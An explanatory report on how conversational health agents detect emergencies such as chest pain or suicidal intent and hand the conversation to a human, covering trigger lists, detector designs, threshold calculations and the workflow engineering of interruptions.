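# Safety interruption and handover to a human in conversational health agents

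## What a safety interruption is and where it sits in a health conversation

A conversational health agent is a computer program that provides a health service by talking with a person in text or speech. It may take a medical history before an appointment, renew a prescription, coach someone with diabetes or answer questions after surgery. Recent agents mostly run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which writes each reply from the conversation so far. The conversation usually follows a plan. A safety interruption happens when the person mentions something that may be an emergency, such as chest pain or a wish to die. A separate check then stops the planned conversation and starts the steps that bring in a human.

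### How the agent works

Definitions of conversational agents tend to be broad. *Conversational Agents in Health Care*, which drew on interviews with twelve specialists, includes any digital interface that holds a live dialogue in natural language. Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational health agents*, also require an agent to be able to look up a person's data, run an analysis and plan several steps ahead.

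The open-source framework openCHA has three parts. An interface takes in the person's messages, pictures or audio. External sources, such as health records, knowledge bases and analysis programs, supply what the language model lacks. The *orchestrator* sits between the two and decides which phase, model or tool runs next. Within it, a planner (itself a language model) turns a question into a sequence of tasks. In one setting, the planner drafts three sequences, lists the pros and cons of each and picks one. An executor then carries out the tasks and returns the results, often over several rounds, and a store keeps the intermediate data for later steps.

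Google's newest consumer system has a similar layout. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a central orchestrator that splits a request among specialist agents for data analysis, medical knowledge and coaching, then merges their work into one reply. A person who asks how to sleep better sees a single conversation and cannot tell how many components contributed to it.

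Many agents also divide the conversation into *phases*, each with its own goal and instructions. The clearest example is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system for diagnostic conversations. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted it to interview patients of a Boston clinic by text chat before their urgent care visits. That version has five phases:

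1. **Intake.** The agent opens the conversation, collects basic details and asks for the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It asks about symptoms and medical background, choosing questions that fill gaps or test a possible diagnosis.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks further questions to separate the likely diagnoses, then summarises the story so that the patient can correct it.
4. **Delivering the assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, worded tentatively, for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
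5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers remaining questions until the patient ends the chat.

Across all five, AMIE maintains a saved state consisting of a summary of the patient, a working list of diagnoses, the information still missing and a draft management plan.

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier, three-phase version of AMIE moves from one phase to the next. During history taking, a decision module uses the language model to judge whether it has enough information for a reasonable list of diagnoses. If it doesn't, the agent asks the patient another question. If it does, the next phase begins. A patient who mentions chest pain may get sensible questions about it, but the rule for changing phase tests only for completeness and can only move the conversation forward.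 In the Boston study, a physician watched every chat for danger by screen sharing and could stop it.

### Why danger can surface in any phase

Screening for emergencies only at the start of a conversation can miss important information that emerges later. The Boston clinic also screened at the start, and its triage staff had already judged that no participant needed emergency care. Of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE, the study team had to exclude two partway through, one over a pregnancy-related matter and one over a mental health concern. In both cases, the chart gave a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. The team treated these as eligibility problems and recorded no safety stop, and two patients are too few to give a useful rate. However, this kind of mismatch is familiar in ordinary medicine. *Communication Tools for the Modern Doctor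 Bag*, a 2011 guide for physicians, cites research in which doctor and patient disagreed about the main problem in up to half of visits.

Symptoms also come up in conversations about something else. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health agents in Kenya, South Africa and India. The Kenyan agent coaches women on diabetes, food and exercise. In one test conversation, a user who is 30 weeks pregnant reports a headache and blurry vision, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy. Mittal and colleagues think such disclosures happen because people fear judgement less from a machine, and so tell it things they would keep from a clinician. A language model played the users, in roles that local staff had compared with real chats. The tests therefore show which disclosures the staff find realistic, but not how often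 they happen.

In real conversations, a fact about the user and the message that makes it dangerous may be far apart. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first from the recent turns alone and then with a profile of what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share of high-risk conversations by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for that user. Advice to fast, for instance, is mostly harmless to a healthy adult but risky for someone with an eating disorder. Nobody checked whether harm followed, but the model's ratings suggest that a safety check that reads only the latest message will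 miss some risks, and that it needs access to the saved state.

Patients may also raise a new problem as the visit closes, which doctors call the "by the way syndrome". *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps* treats this as a regular feature of the closing phase, and studies of recorded visits support that view. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of such studies, cites British recordings from the late 1980s in which patients often brought up second and third topics late in the visit, and Danish recordings in which they did so just as the doctor began arranging what would happen next.

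*Agenda navigation in consultations covering multiple topics* follows one such visit. A woman at her annual diabetes check-up asked about her blood tests, then about a medicine her pharmacy could not get, then about a wound that kept coming back. She next said she thought she had lost weight, and only after that mentioned diarrhoea and half a year of changed bowel habits. By the end, the doctor was explaining a bowel examination. An agent that closed the session after dealing with the test results and the medicine would have missed the bowel symptoms.

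Each of AMIE's phases has its own prompts and logic, so a rule about chest pain in the history-taking instructions has no effect during wrap-up unless someone has written it there too. The alternative is a *safety gate*, a check separate from the model that writes the replies, which can stop the normal workflow during any phase. Healink, a Chinese system for following up patients after they leave hospital, has a similar check. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that begins with an emergency routing module, which is meant to intercept life-threatening messages before the memory and retrieval modules run.

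### Two invented cases

Two invented cases give a sense of what a safety gate has to cope with.

In the *refill case*, a man uses his clinic's agent to renew his blood pressure tablets. The agent has confirmed the dose, asked about side effects and queued the order for a doctor's approval. During wrap-up, it asks whether he needs anything else. He writes that he would like to collect the tablets from a different pharmacy, and that his chest has felt tight since this morning, probably from moving furniture. The clinic has a nurse on duty.

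In the *coaching case*, a woman uses a wellbeing app from a company with no clinical staff. During an evening exercise, the app prompts her to name three things she is looking forward to next month. She types that she doesn't expect to be here next month, and that it will be easier for everyone. The next step in the exercise is a prompt for her second item.

Neither of them asks for help. He has supplied an innocent explanation, and her sentence could, at a stretch, be about moving away.

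### From detection to record

A complete response has six steps, and the vocabulary of the subject attaches to them.

1. **Detect.** The safety gate compares what the person has written, and what the system already has on file, with a set of *triggers*. A trigger is a defined sign that calls for an interruption. Chest tightness is fairly easy to define as one, and a veiled hint at suicide much less so. The gate can go wrong in two directions: a *missed escalation* is a case that needed a human and set off nothing, and a *false alarm* is an interruption in a case that did not need one.
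2. **Interrupt.** The *interruption* itself is the forced move out of the current phase, whether or not that phase has met its goals. The man's question about the pharmacy waits. The woman gets no prompt for a second item.
3. **Reach a human.** The conversation enters the *escalation path*, the steps that lead from the interruption to a responsible human, with fallbacks if nobody answers. Where the system connects the person live, instead of only giving a number to call, the transfer is a *warm handoff*. The refill agent has a nurse to hand off to. The coaching app has to find someone outside the company.
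4. **Hold.** A *latch* keeps the interruption in force until an authorised human lifts it. If the man writes a minute later that the tightness has gone, the agent does not go back to the pharmacy question.
5. **Release.** The *release* is the recorded decision that lets the normal conversation resume. In the refill case the nurse might make it after speaking to the man.
6. **Record.** The *event record* is the stored account of the whole episode, from trigger to release. The system has to start writing it at the trigger, since an account that someone reconstructs afterwards will have gaps.

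The safety gate can also break down or become unreachable. A system that *fails closed* then stops or restricts the agent, so that the conversation does not continue unmonitored.

A safety interruption can fail at a late step even when the earlier steps have worked. In the Kenyan agent that Mittal and colleagues tested, the action that asked for a clinician's review also ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. In one simulated conversation, the user's next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu, where neither the agent nor a human would deal with it. The agent had detected the problem and decided to involve a clinician, but it did not hold the conversation for one.

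### What an interruption is not

In this report, an interruption means that the system breaks off its own plan, whereas research on voice agents usually uses the word for a patient talking over the system. Several ordinary features of health agents can also be mistaken for a safety interruption in a transcript.

A refusal withholds an answer without otherwise changing the conversation. Mittal and colleagues tested a South African agent that supports parents and teachers of children with hearing problems. One simulated parent described a child with suspected meningitis after an ear infection and pressed the agent to agree that treatment could wait until morning. After its developers revised it, the agent refused seven times but never went further than suggesting a clinic or pharmacy "soon". The refusals were correct but did not help get the child to emergency care.

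Limits on what an agent may write resemble a safety gate, but they control the agent's replies, whereas a safety gate has to respond to what the patient says. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a version of AMIE in which a guardrail agent checks every draft reply and rewords any that contains medical advice for the individual patient. If a patient reports a tight chest, even a perfectly worded reply may still be the wrong next step.

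Advice to see a doctor comes closer, since it points towards a human. But it leaves the person to get there on their own, and the model may take the advice back a few turns later. The advice may not even be delivered. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery, using four fast language models of the kind that voice services need. A simulated patient asked about sensitivity to light, then cut in halfway through the answer and changed the subject. Each of the four models failed to deliver the full required content in all 30 calls. Without the cut, three of them never failed and the fourth failed four times. In the paper's printed example, the lost part is the advice on when to seek urgent help, and the agent simply answers the new question. Such abrupt changes of subject are uncommon in practice (3 of the 27 overlaps the team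 found in 35 real calls), so this is close to a worst case. It still shows that advice can be lost because it is only text in a conversation, whereas a safety interruption changes what the system does next.

Routine human approval is the easiest of these to mistake for a safeguard against emergencies, because a clinician is involved. Utah is running a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the aim as automating routine, guideline-based renewals. Human doctors review every refill order in the initial phase, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and the company expects to move to fully automated refills soon. A physician also reviews the notes and the draft message to the patient in the guardrailed AMIE, but only after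 the conversation is over.

In this kind of approval, a reviewer checks the agent's proposed action in every case, whenever they get to it. Suppose the refill case ran this way, with no safety gate. Two hours after the chat, a doctor opens the queue and finds an order for blood pressure tablets at the usual dose, with no side effects reported. The order is fine and the doctor approves it, but the line about the man's chest comes later in the transcript, after the order.

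## Choosing what triggers an interruption and how sure the check must be

A safety gate can stop a conversation only for reasons its builders have specified, so they have to write down which signs count, what should happen for each, and how likely a real danger must be before the gate interrupts. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that for medication questions designers should fix the triggers in the system's logic beforehand, because users may not recognise when a question has gone beyond what they can safely manage. The same holds for symptoms, as in the refill case, where the man mentions a chest symptom in passing and attributes it to the furniture.

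### Writing the trigger list

Medical red flags are symptoms that may mean an emergency. The well-known ones are easy to list, and systems tend to catch them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used written cases to test how soon OpenAI's consumer health tool would tell patients to get care. The tool never underrated the urgency of textbook emergencies such as stroke or anaphylaxis. But for worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood), which become dangerous gradually, 33 of 64 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. Most of these errors came from the asthma case, where the tool's explanations mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide but discounted it.

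Two conditions are too few to estimate a general error rate, and later models may do better. On breathing questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses to high-risk cases showed too little urgency, compared with 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's. The asthma case still suggests that a list of red flags should include signs that a known illness is getting worse, such as a rescue inhaler that has brought no relief after four uses.

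For self-harm, a team can borrow clinicians' definitions. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals label Reddit posts for several kinds of crisis. Active suicidal ideation means a stated intent, method or preparation, such as having bought pills. Passive ideation is a wish to die without a plan. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, or having the urge to, without suicidal intent. The professionals also labelled each crisis as ongoing or past, choosing "ongoing" when both fit.

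The level of response should rise when a patient names a suicide method. In ChatGPT Health, the crisis banner instead appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood results to the same case. A trigger entry should state that unrelated good news does not cancel the trigger.

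Danger from others includes partner violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. The definitions Byun and colleagues used count financial control and emotional manipulation as partner violence. Their annotators labelled only what had happened to the writer, so a post about a friend whose husband choked her did not count. A live agent should include such cases, especially if it serves parents or carers, whose messages are mostly about somebody else.

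Some triggers concern the conversation itself. Brodeur and colleagues told supervising physicians to stop an AMIE chat on any of four grounds, two of which were of this kind: distress over the AI interaction and a request to end the session. The other two were danger to self or others and potential clinical harm. A request for a human is the simplest trigger, since detecting it takes no clinical judgement. The person should not have to give a reason or ask twice.

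The last group is needs beyond the agent's scope, which the team can define only after it has said what the agent is for. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, runs an AI coach for use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) lists what the coach must leave to others: changes to a treatment plan, medication advice, diagnosis, trauma work and crisis intervention. In one test conversation, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and, over several turns, reveals taking more than the prescribed dose. A conversation like this may contain no single alarming message, so the entry for this trigger has to describe the situation as well as the words.

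### Tiers, from a check-in question to a full stop

Tiered responses let a team include vaguer signs as triggers, because not every trigger has to stop the conversation. At lower levels of concern, Grow Therapy's system asks the client a question and offers resources while the conversation continues. For instance, it may ask a client who describes conflict with a partner whether home feels safe. For active suicidal ideation, active self-harm or signs of danger, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist.

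Indirect signs of suicide risk suit the lower tier. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a wellbeing chatbot, Sona, that is instructed to ask a direct safety question when such signs occur together. Examples include hopelessness, feeling like a burden, veiled references to not being alive, and giving possessions away. The woman in the coaching case shows two of these signs in one sentence when she says that she doesn't expect to be here next month and that it will be easier for everyone.

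The risk of a lower tier is that the agent asks a question when it should escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in scripted healthcare episodes where each could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. In episodes that called for escalation, the strongest model escalated 68% of the time and asked a question 29% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B escalated in 10% and asked in 70%. A third model escalated less and asked more when prompted to look for risk and to treat a missed escalation as worse than an unnecessary one. All five are far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents, but this error is easy to build in. The trigger list should therefore specify which signs require escalation without a question, and what the agent does if the answer to a question is unclear or never comes.

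An invented extract for the refill and coaching agents might read as follows.

| Trigger | Example entry | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Medical red flag | New chest pain or tightness, whatever cause the person suggests | Full stop |
| Self-harm, explicit | Current intent, method or preparation | Full stop |
| Self-harm, indirect | Two or more indirect signs together | Direct question; full stop if the answer is yes, unclear or missing |
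| Danger from others | Conflict at home with no mention of violence | Question about safety; full stop if there is current danger |
| Distress caused by the agent | The person says the chat is making them feel worse | End the exercise and offer a human |
| Request for a human | Any such request, with or without a reason | Transfer |
| Beyond scope | Taking more than the prescribed dose | Stop the task and involve a clinician |

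### Phrase rules, language models and combinations

The simplest detector searches each message for fixed words or patterns. In *ECHO*, Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026) describe a health assistant, tested mainly in Turkish, whose first check takes less than a millisecond. One of its rules fires when the name of a medicine appears close to a word for self-harm. Such rules need almost no computing power and a clinician can read them, but they match spelling without interpreting meaning.

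Zheng and colleagues tested their rules by rewording 30 phrases that the rules had detected. Recall, the share of true cases that a detector flags, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. A rule for "shortness of breath" missed "dyspnea". The team chose wordings that avoided the patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how many real patients the rules would miss. The false alarms are more informative. The rules fired on "no blisters", on suicidal thoughts that were past or that the text denied, and on "pharmacy, lot number", which contains "arm" followed by "numb". The last error matters for the refill agent, because almost all of its conversations mention a pharmacy.

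A language model that reads the whole conversation can handle rewording, denial and context. Grow Therapy chose this design over word filters and runs the safety model separately from the coach. On the 600 test posts in CRADLE Bench, the three strongest models of 2025 each recovered 87% to 88% of the clinicians' labels, and a majority vote among them recovered 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no usable output for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. A safety gate has to treat a missing output as an alarm, since the blocked messages may be among the most serious.

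Models also differ in how readily they flag a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of automated judges for chatbot safety, three models checked the same 3,000 items for crises. They disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, yet Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. A team that switched from GPT-5 to Claude would see about 50% more alarms, even with the same trigger list.

High recall alone is a poor reason to trust a detector, because a detector that flagged everything would have 100% recall. The crisis detector in *Copewell* (2026), a mental wellness system, caught all 30 test cases but tended to flag exaggeration as danger.

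Many systems combine methods. In ECHO, messages that pass the phrase rules go to a small trained classifier, which caught 90.6% of the unsafe queries in a test set and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. It mostly missed severe problems phrased as routine questions, which is how the man in the refill case writes. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system in which a light classifier reads each message together with all earlier turns and sorts it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower reasoning step then tries to separate true risk from false positives before any escalation starts.

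A hybrid can also use the language model to extract the symptoms, then apply fixed rules to interpret them. The best evidence for this design comes from India.

### The Noora Health study

Noora Health is a non-profit organisation whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the organisation changed its emergency detector. The old detector was a language model, prompted with a list of danger signs, that labelled each message as an emergency or not. Nurses could overrule it. To understand a mistake, someone had to read the model's reasoning for that message. Any change to the prompt required a full new evaluation, in case it had broken something else.

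The new system, TRACE, first translates the message into English. A language model then extracts the symptoms, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. It uses a clinician-written vocabulary that maps 745 everyday phrasings to 184 symptoms. For example, "Baby is not moving" and the Hindi "bachcha move nahi kar raha" both become "reduced fetal movement". A rule engine, not the language model, then makes the decision based on the symptoms and the patient's record.

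The clinicians wrote 231 rules. Of these, 141 need only one symptom, such as a seizure, regardless of context. The other 90 also need a second symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement counts only from the second trimester.

Jagga and colleagues compared four systems on 427 real patient messages held out from development. Two clinicians independently labelled each message, and 147 of the 427 were emergencies. The clinicians agreed on 83% of the full set of 769 messages, and the senior clinician's label was used for the rest. All four systems used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same translations. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

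| System | Emergencies missed (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: model with a list of danger signs | 64 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Model with the new rules in its prompt | 24 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.689 |
| TRACE without inferred patient context | 28 | 71 | 0.810 | 0.706 |
| TRACE | 28 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.702 |

TRACE caught more emergencies than the old system but also raised more false alarms. Recall, the share of emergencies caught, rose from 0.565 to 0.810, while precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.654 to 0.620. F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.606 to 0.702.

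Most of that gain came from writing the rules down. Putting them in the old model's prompt raised recall to 0.837, which is within the margin of error of TRACE's result. Inferring extra context from the message also made no measurable difference. TRACE's added benefit is that staff can trace a mistake to one step. In one missed case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves. In a false alarm, the model extracted "breathing difficulty" in the mother from a question about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. Extraction errors like this go to the engineers.

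TRACE went live in June 2026 and has since processed 152,421 messages, flagging 18.7% as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as over-escalations, the paper's term for false alarms, compared with 38% on the test set. The paper does not explain the difference, but it notes that nurses work under time pressure and can make mistakes when they correct a label. Nurses reported no increase in missed emergencies, though they could report only the misses that someone noticed. The clinicians have added 48 rules since launch.

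TRACE still missed about one emergency in five on the test set. It classifies one message at a time, and a symptom missing from its vocabulary cannot trigger a rule. It also supports nurses who already read the messages, so a false alarm matters less than it would in an agent that talks to patients on its own. The approach works well for medical red flags, but veiled hints at suicide are harder to reduce to a vocabulary, and a model that processes the whole conversation is better suited to them. An agent that may meet both kinds of danger probably needs both detectors, with a few phrase rules as a backup, although none of these studies tested that combination.

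### Where to set the threshold

However a detector works, someone has to decide how sure it must be. The calculation starts from what each outcome is worth. Zheng and colleagues assign a benefit to each correct decision and a cost to each error:

- u_TP is the benefit of interrupting when the person needs a human.
- u_TN is the benefit of carrying on when the person does not.
- c_FP is the cost of a false alarm.
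- c_FN is the cost of a missed escalation.

Let *p* be the probability that the person really needs a human. On average, interrupting is worth p × u_TP − (1 − p) × c_FP. Carrying on is worth (1 − p) × u_TN − p × c_FN. Interrupting is the better choice when the first amount is larger, which means when p × (u_TP + c_FN) is greater than (1 − p) × (u_TN + c_FP). Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > (u_TN + c_FP) / (u_TN + c_FP + u_TP + c_FN)

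If all four values are 1, the gate should interrupt when a real need is more likely than not. Zheng and colleagues set the penalty for a missed escalation at 5 and the other three values at 1, which gives a threshold of 2/8, or 0.25. Raising that penalty to 10 lowers the threshold to 2/13, or about 0.15. An unnecessary check-in question does less harm than an unnecessary full stop, so the lower tier has a smaller c_FP and should have a lower threshold.

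These weights are policy choices. Zheng and colleagues state that neither 5 nor 10 is an estimate of clinical harm or staff time, and that whoever deploys the agent should set the figures with their clinical team. Liu and Liu favour cautious thresholds for crisis detection in higher-risk products, which amounts to giving missed cases a high weight.

The penalty assigned to a missed case can determine which detector scores better. In the Noora test, the model with rules in its prompt missed four fewer emergencies than TRACE but raised 14 more false alarms. Under the formula, TRACE scores slightly better if the penalty for a missed case is 5, the two tie at 6, and the other system scores better at 10. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a team that has not set its penalties has no way to choose between such systems.

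The formula also assumes that the detector's probabilities are accurate, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across the five models and differed little between right and wrong decisions. A cut-off based on confidence alone brought no improvement for any of them. A score based mainly on explicit warning signs, with a cut-off tuned on separate examples, worked better. It reduced the share of missed escalations from 32–97% to 12–24%, with false alarms in 7–17% of the episodes that needed no escalation. The warning signs came from the same brittle phrase rules, which were written with the test scenarios in mind, so the size of the gain would not carry over to real patients.

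A team has to tune its cut-off on labelled conversations from its own service, because error rates from other products are a weak guide. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underrated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of cases and overrated it in 8% to 29%. The 2% figure may be partly due to a stricter definition of underrating.

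### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector, such as the classifier behind Sona's alerts, produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Glasner and colleagues report that in testing, the classifier flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal ideation and only 2 of 309 without any sign of crisis.

Suppose that an agent holds 100,000 conversations and that 1 in 1,000 involves such a crisis. The classifier would catch all 100 real cases, but it would also flag 2 in 309 of the other 99,900 conversations, or about 647. Roughly 13% of the 747 alarms would be real.

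The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on both the crisis rate and the false alarm rate. If 1 conversation in 100 involved a crisis, about 61% of the alarms would be real. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from a small sample of 309 dialogues. At the original crisis rate, its margin of error allows for about 200 to 2,300 false alarms, so the share of real alarms could be as high as a third or as low as 4%.

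Borderline cases further reduce the share of alarms that are real. The 309 dialogues were "strict negatives", which contained neither a confirmed ongoing crisis nor anything else that should raise an alert. Real traffic also includes people who wish they could disappear, describe a suicide attempt from years ago, or say their job is killing them. If 2 in 100 conversations were of this kind and the classifier flagged a quarter of them, it would raise 500 more alarms, and only about 8% of all alarms would be real. Grow Therapy had to recalibrate its thresholds after too many clients with panic symptoms were sent to crisis resources.

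Detectors are also weakest in this middle range. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of mostly older models, found that chatbots' judgements were adequate at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. Clinicians also find intermediate risk hard to judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians' ratings of simulated users matched the risk level researchers had set in advance 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were one level apart. Many borderline conversations therefore have no agreed risk level against which to judge a detector.

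A trigger that treats every borderline sign as an emergency can flag most users. In *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, a study of a wellbeing app, almost any answer above zero on a set of self-harm questions counted as a risk. This rule flagged 140 participants, 60% of the total, at the start. Thirty said the flag was an error, and 43 did not answer the phone. Of the 67 whom staff reached, 51 said they could keep themselves safe, and 16 received a safety plan, although none was at imminent risk.

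By the threshold formula, if 13% of alarms are real, a full stop on every alarm makes sense only if a missed case does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. A team may well decide that this is true for suicide, and staff its escalation path for seven or eight alarms per real case. Otherwise, it needs a second check before the full stop, either by a slower model or by asking the person directly. The second check will also miss some real cases. If two checks in a row each catch 95% of cases and their errors are independent, together they will catch about 90%.

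## Building an interruption that works from every phase

The trigger list and the threshold determine when the safety gate should interrupt. The orchestrator must then carry out the interruption from whichever phase the person is in, even if a reply is half written or an order half placed. Most of this is ordinary software engineering, and the best guides to it are older work on control systems and business workflows.

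### One exit for the whole conversation

The obvious way to build an interruption is to write a check for each trigger into every phase. Suppose the refill agent has four phases: confirming the dose, asking about side effects, placing the order and wrapping up. With seven triggers, as in the invented table above, the team would have to write 28 rules and keep them consistent.

When the clinic adds a fifth phase, in which the patient chooses a pharmacy, somebody has to remember to write seven more rules. If nobody does, the agent still runs and every existing test still passes, but a patient who mentions chest pain while choosing a pharmacy gets a list of opening hours. Changing a trigger is just as risky, because the team has to make the same edit in five places.

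Harel (1987) solved the general form of this problem in *Statecharts*. A conventional state diagram needs a separate arrow from every state that an event can end. In one of Harel's examples, pulling a yellow handle ejects the seat in any airborne state. A statechart represents this rule with one box around the airborne states and a single arrow from the box's edge, which applies to every state inside.

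For the refill agent, the box is the normal conversation:

```
Session
├── Normal conversation  ── any full-stop trigger ──> Escalation path
│     ├── Confirm dose
│     ├── Side effects
│     ├── Place order
│     ├── Choose pharmacy   (added later)
│     └── Wrap-up
└── Escalation path
```

The agent is always in exactly one phase of the normal conversation. When a trigger fires, the orchestrator leaves the outer state that contains all the phases. Leaving an outer state also ends whatever is active inside it, as statecharts.dev's *What is a statechart?* explains. So the team writes each trigger once, however many phases there are, and the pharmacy phase gets the same protection as the others.

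This design fails if the person can type somewhere outside the outer state, such as in a main menu or a satisfaction survey. According to *Event Subprocess*, a documentation page for the Camunda workflow engine, the engine listens for an event only while the enclosing process is running. If an agent built this way ended its process at "goodbye", it would stop checking for danger then, even if the chat window stayed open. The outer state should therefore cover every place where the person can send a message.

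Conflicting rules can also stop the interruption from working. In a statechart, a state responds to its own arrows and to those of every box around it, so two arrows for the same event can conflict. For example, the side-effects phase might have its own rule to respond to chest pain by asking how long it has lasted. The outer exit must take priority, and the team should test that it does in the software library they use.

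### Events that stop the work and events that run beside it

*Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0* (BPMN), a standard for describing and running workflows, has a similar mechanism. It distinguishes two kinds of event that can occur during an activity. An interrupting event ends the activity and starts a handler, a separate set of steps for dealing with the event. A non-interrupting event starts a handler while the activity continues.

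These correspond to the two tiers of response, since a full stop is an interrupting event and a check-in question can be a non-interrupting one. The standard warns designers to take care when the handler's steps merge back into the main flow. In the coaching case, suppose the app asks the woman whether she is thinking about ending her life while the exercise is still waiting for her second item. Her answer has to go to the safety gate, because if the orchestrator sends her "yes" to the exercise, the app records it as something she is looking forward to.

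Designers also need to specify exactly when the normal work stops. In a draft of BPMN 2.0, an interrupting handler ended the activity only after the handler had finished. In *BPMN 2.0 FTF Avatar* (2009), an issue log from OMG, which maintains the standard, Stephen White objected that the activity would continue in the meantime, possibly for a long time. In the refill case, the agent would go on discussing pharmacies while the nurse read the alert. Under the corrected wording, normal work stops as soon as the event triggers the handler.

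The correction has two further consequences for a health agent. First, the activity's data remain available while the handler runs, but the engine releases them afterwards, so anything the nurse may need later must be stored permanently. Second, no new handler can start once an interrupting one is running. If the man with the tight chest next writes that he wants to die, the outer exit will not fire again, because he has already left the normal conversation, so the escalation path needs its own check for new triggers.

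### Where the gate runs

A single exit is useful only if a safety check triggers it in time. Designers have put these checks at five points: before the agent writes a reply, while it writes, once the reply is finished, before a tool acts, and after the conversation ends.

Healink, the Chinese follow-up system, has a Safety Router that sorts each message as life-threatening, invalid or malicious, routine, or administrative before the language model writes a reply. Messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis or suicidal thoughts go straight to a human clinician, and the language model writes nothing. Guan and colleagues argue that no language model should handle the response to such a message, so the router relies on hard-coded signs. Their evaluation scored Healink's written answers, so it does not show how many emergencies the router catches.

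ECHO, the Turkish health assistant, also checks the message before it writes, but it fetches the user's history first and passes both to the gate. Unlike Healink's router, which doesn't wait for the memory search, ECHO's gate can take account of a pregnancy or an eating disorder that the user mentioned last month. Most health agents should probably wait for the history, though they can skip it for a few obvious emergencies.

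Fixed rules make an early check predictable but don't guarantee that the whole system is reliable. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, an appointment-booking agent that checks each message against English and Arabic patterns. If a message matches, the agent sends a prewritten reply and bypasses the language model. In 150 invented safety scenarios covering emergencies, requests for medical advice and attempts to go beyond the agent's scope, CareConnect responded correctly in 144 (96%) and failed in six.

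Grow Therapy's coach sends each client message to a coaching model and a safety model at the same time. The system holds the coaching model's reply and shows it to the client only if the safety model has found nothing serious. Otherwise, as Scult and colleagues describe, the system pauses the conversation and shows the crisis response instead.

A check on the finished reply serves a different purpose, since it can catch a dangerous mistake by the agent. Healink also compares every medicine in a drafted answer with the patient's prescription record and blocks answers that mention a drug the patient has not been prescribed. Like AMIE's guardrail agent, this check covers only what the agent writes.

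The same limit applies to a check before a tool acts. Polaris, a telephone agent from the company Hippocratic AI, surrounds its main conversation model with more than thirty supervisor models. Some guide the dialogue as it happens. Others take longer to reason and make the agent pause for verification before a sensitive action. Each tool also has conditions that must hold before and after it runs. After the agent books an appointment, for example, a checker can query the scheduling system to confirm that the booking exists. These checks protect the patient from a wrong action, but they don't run in a conversation where the agent takes no action.

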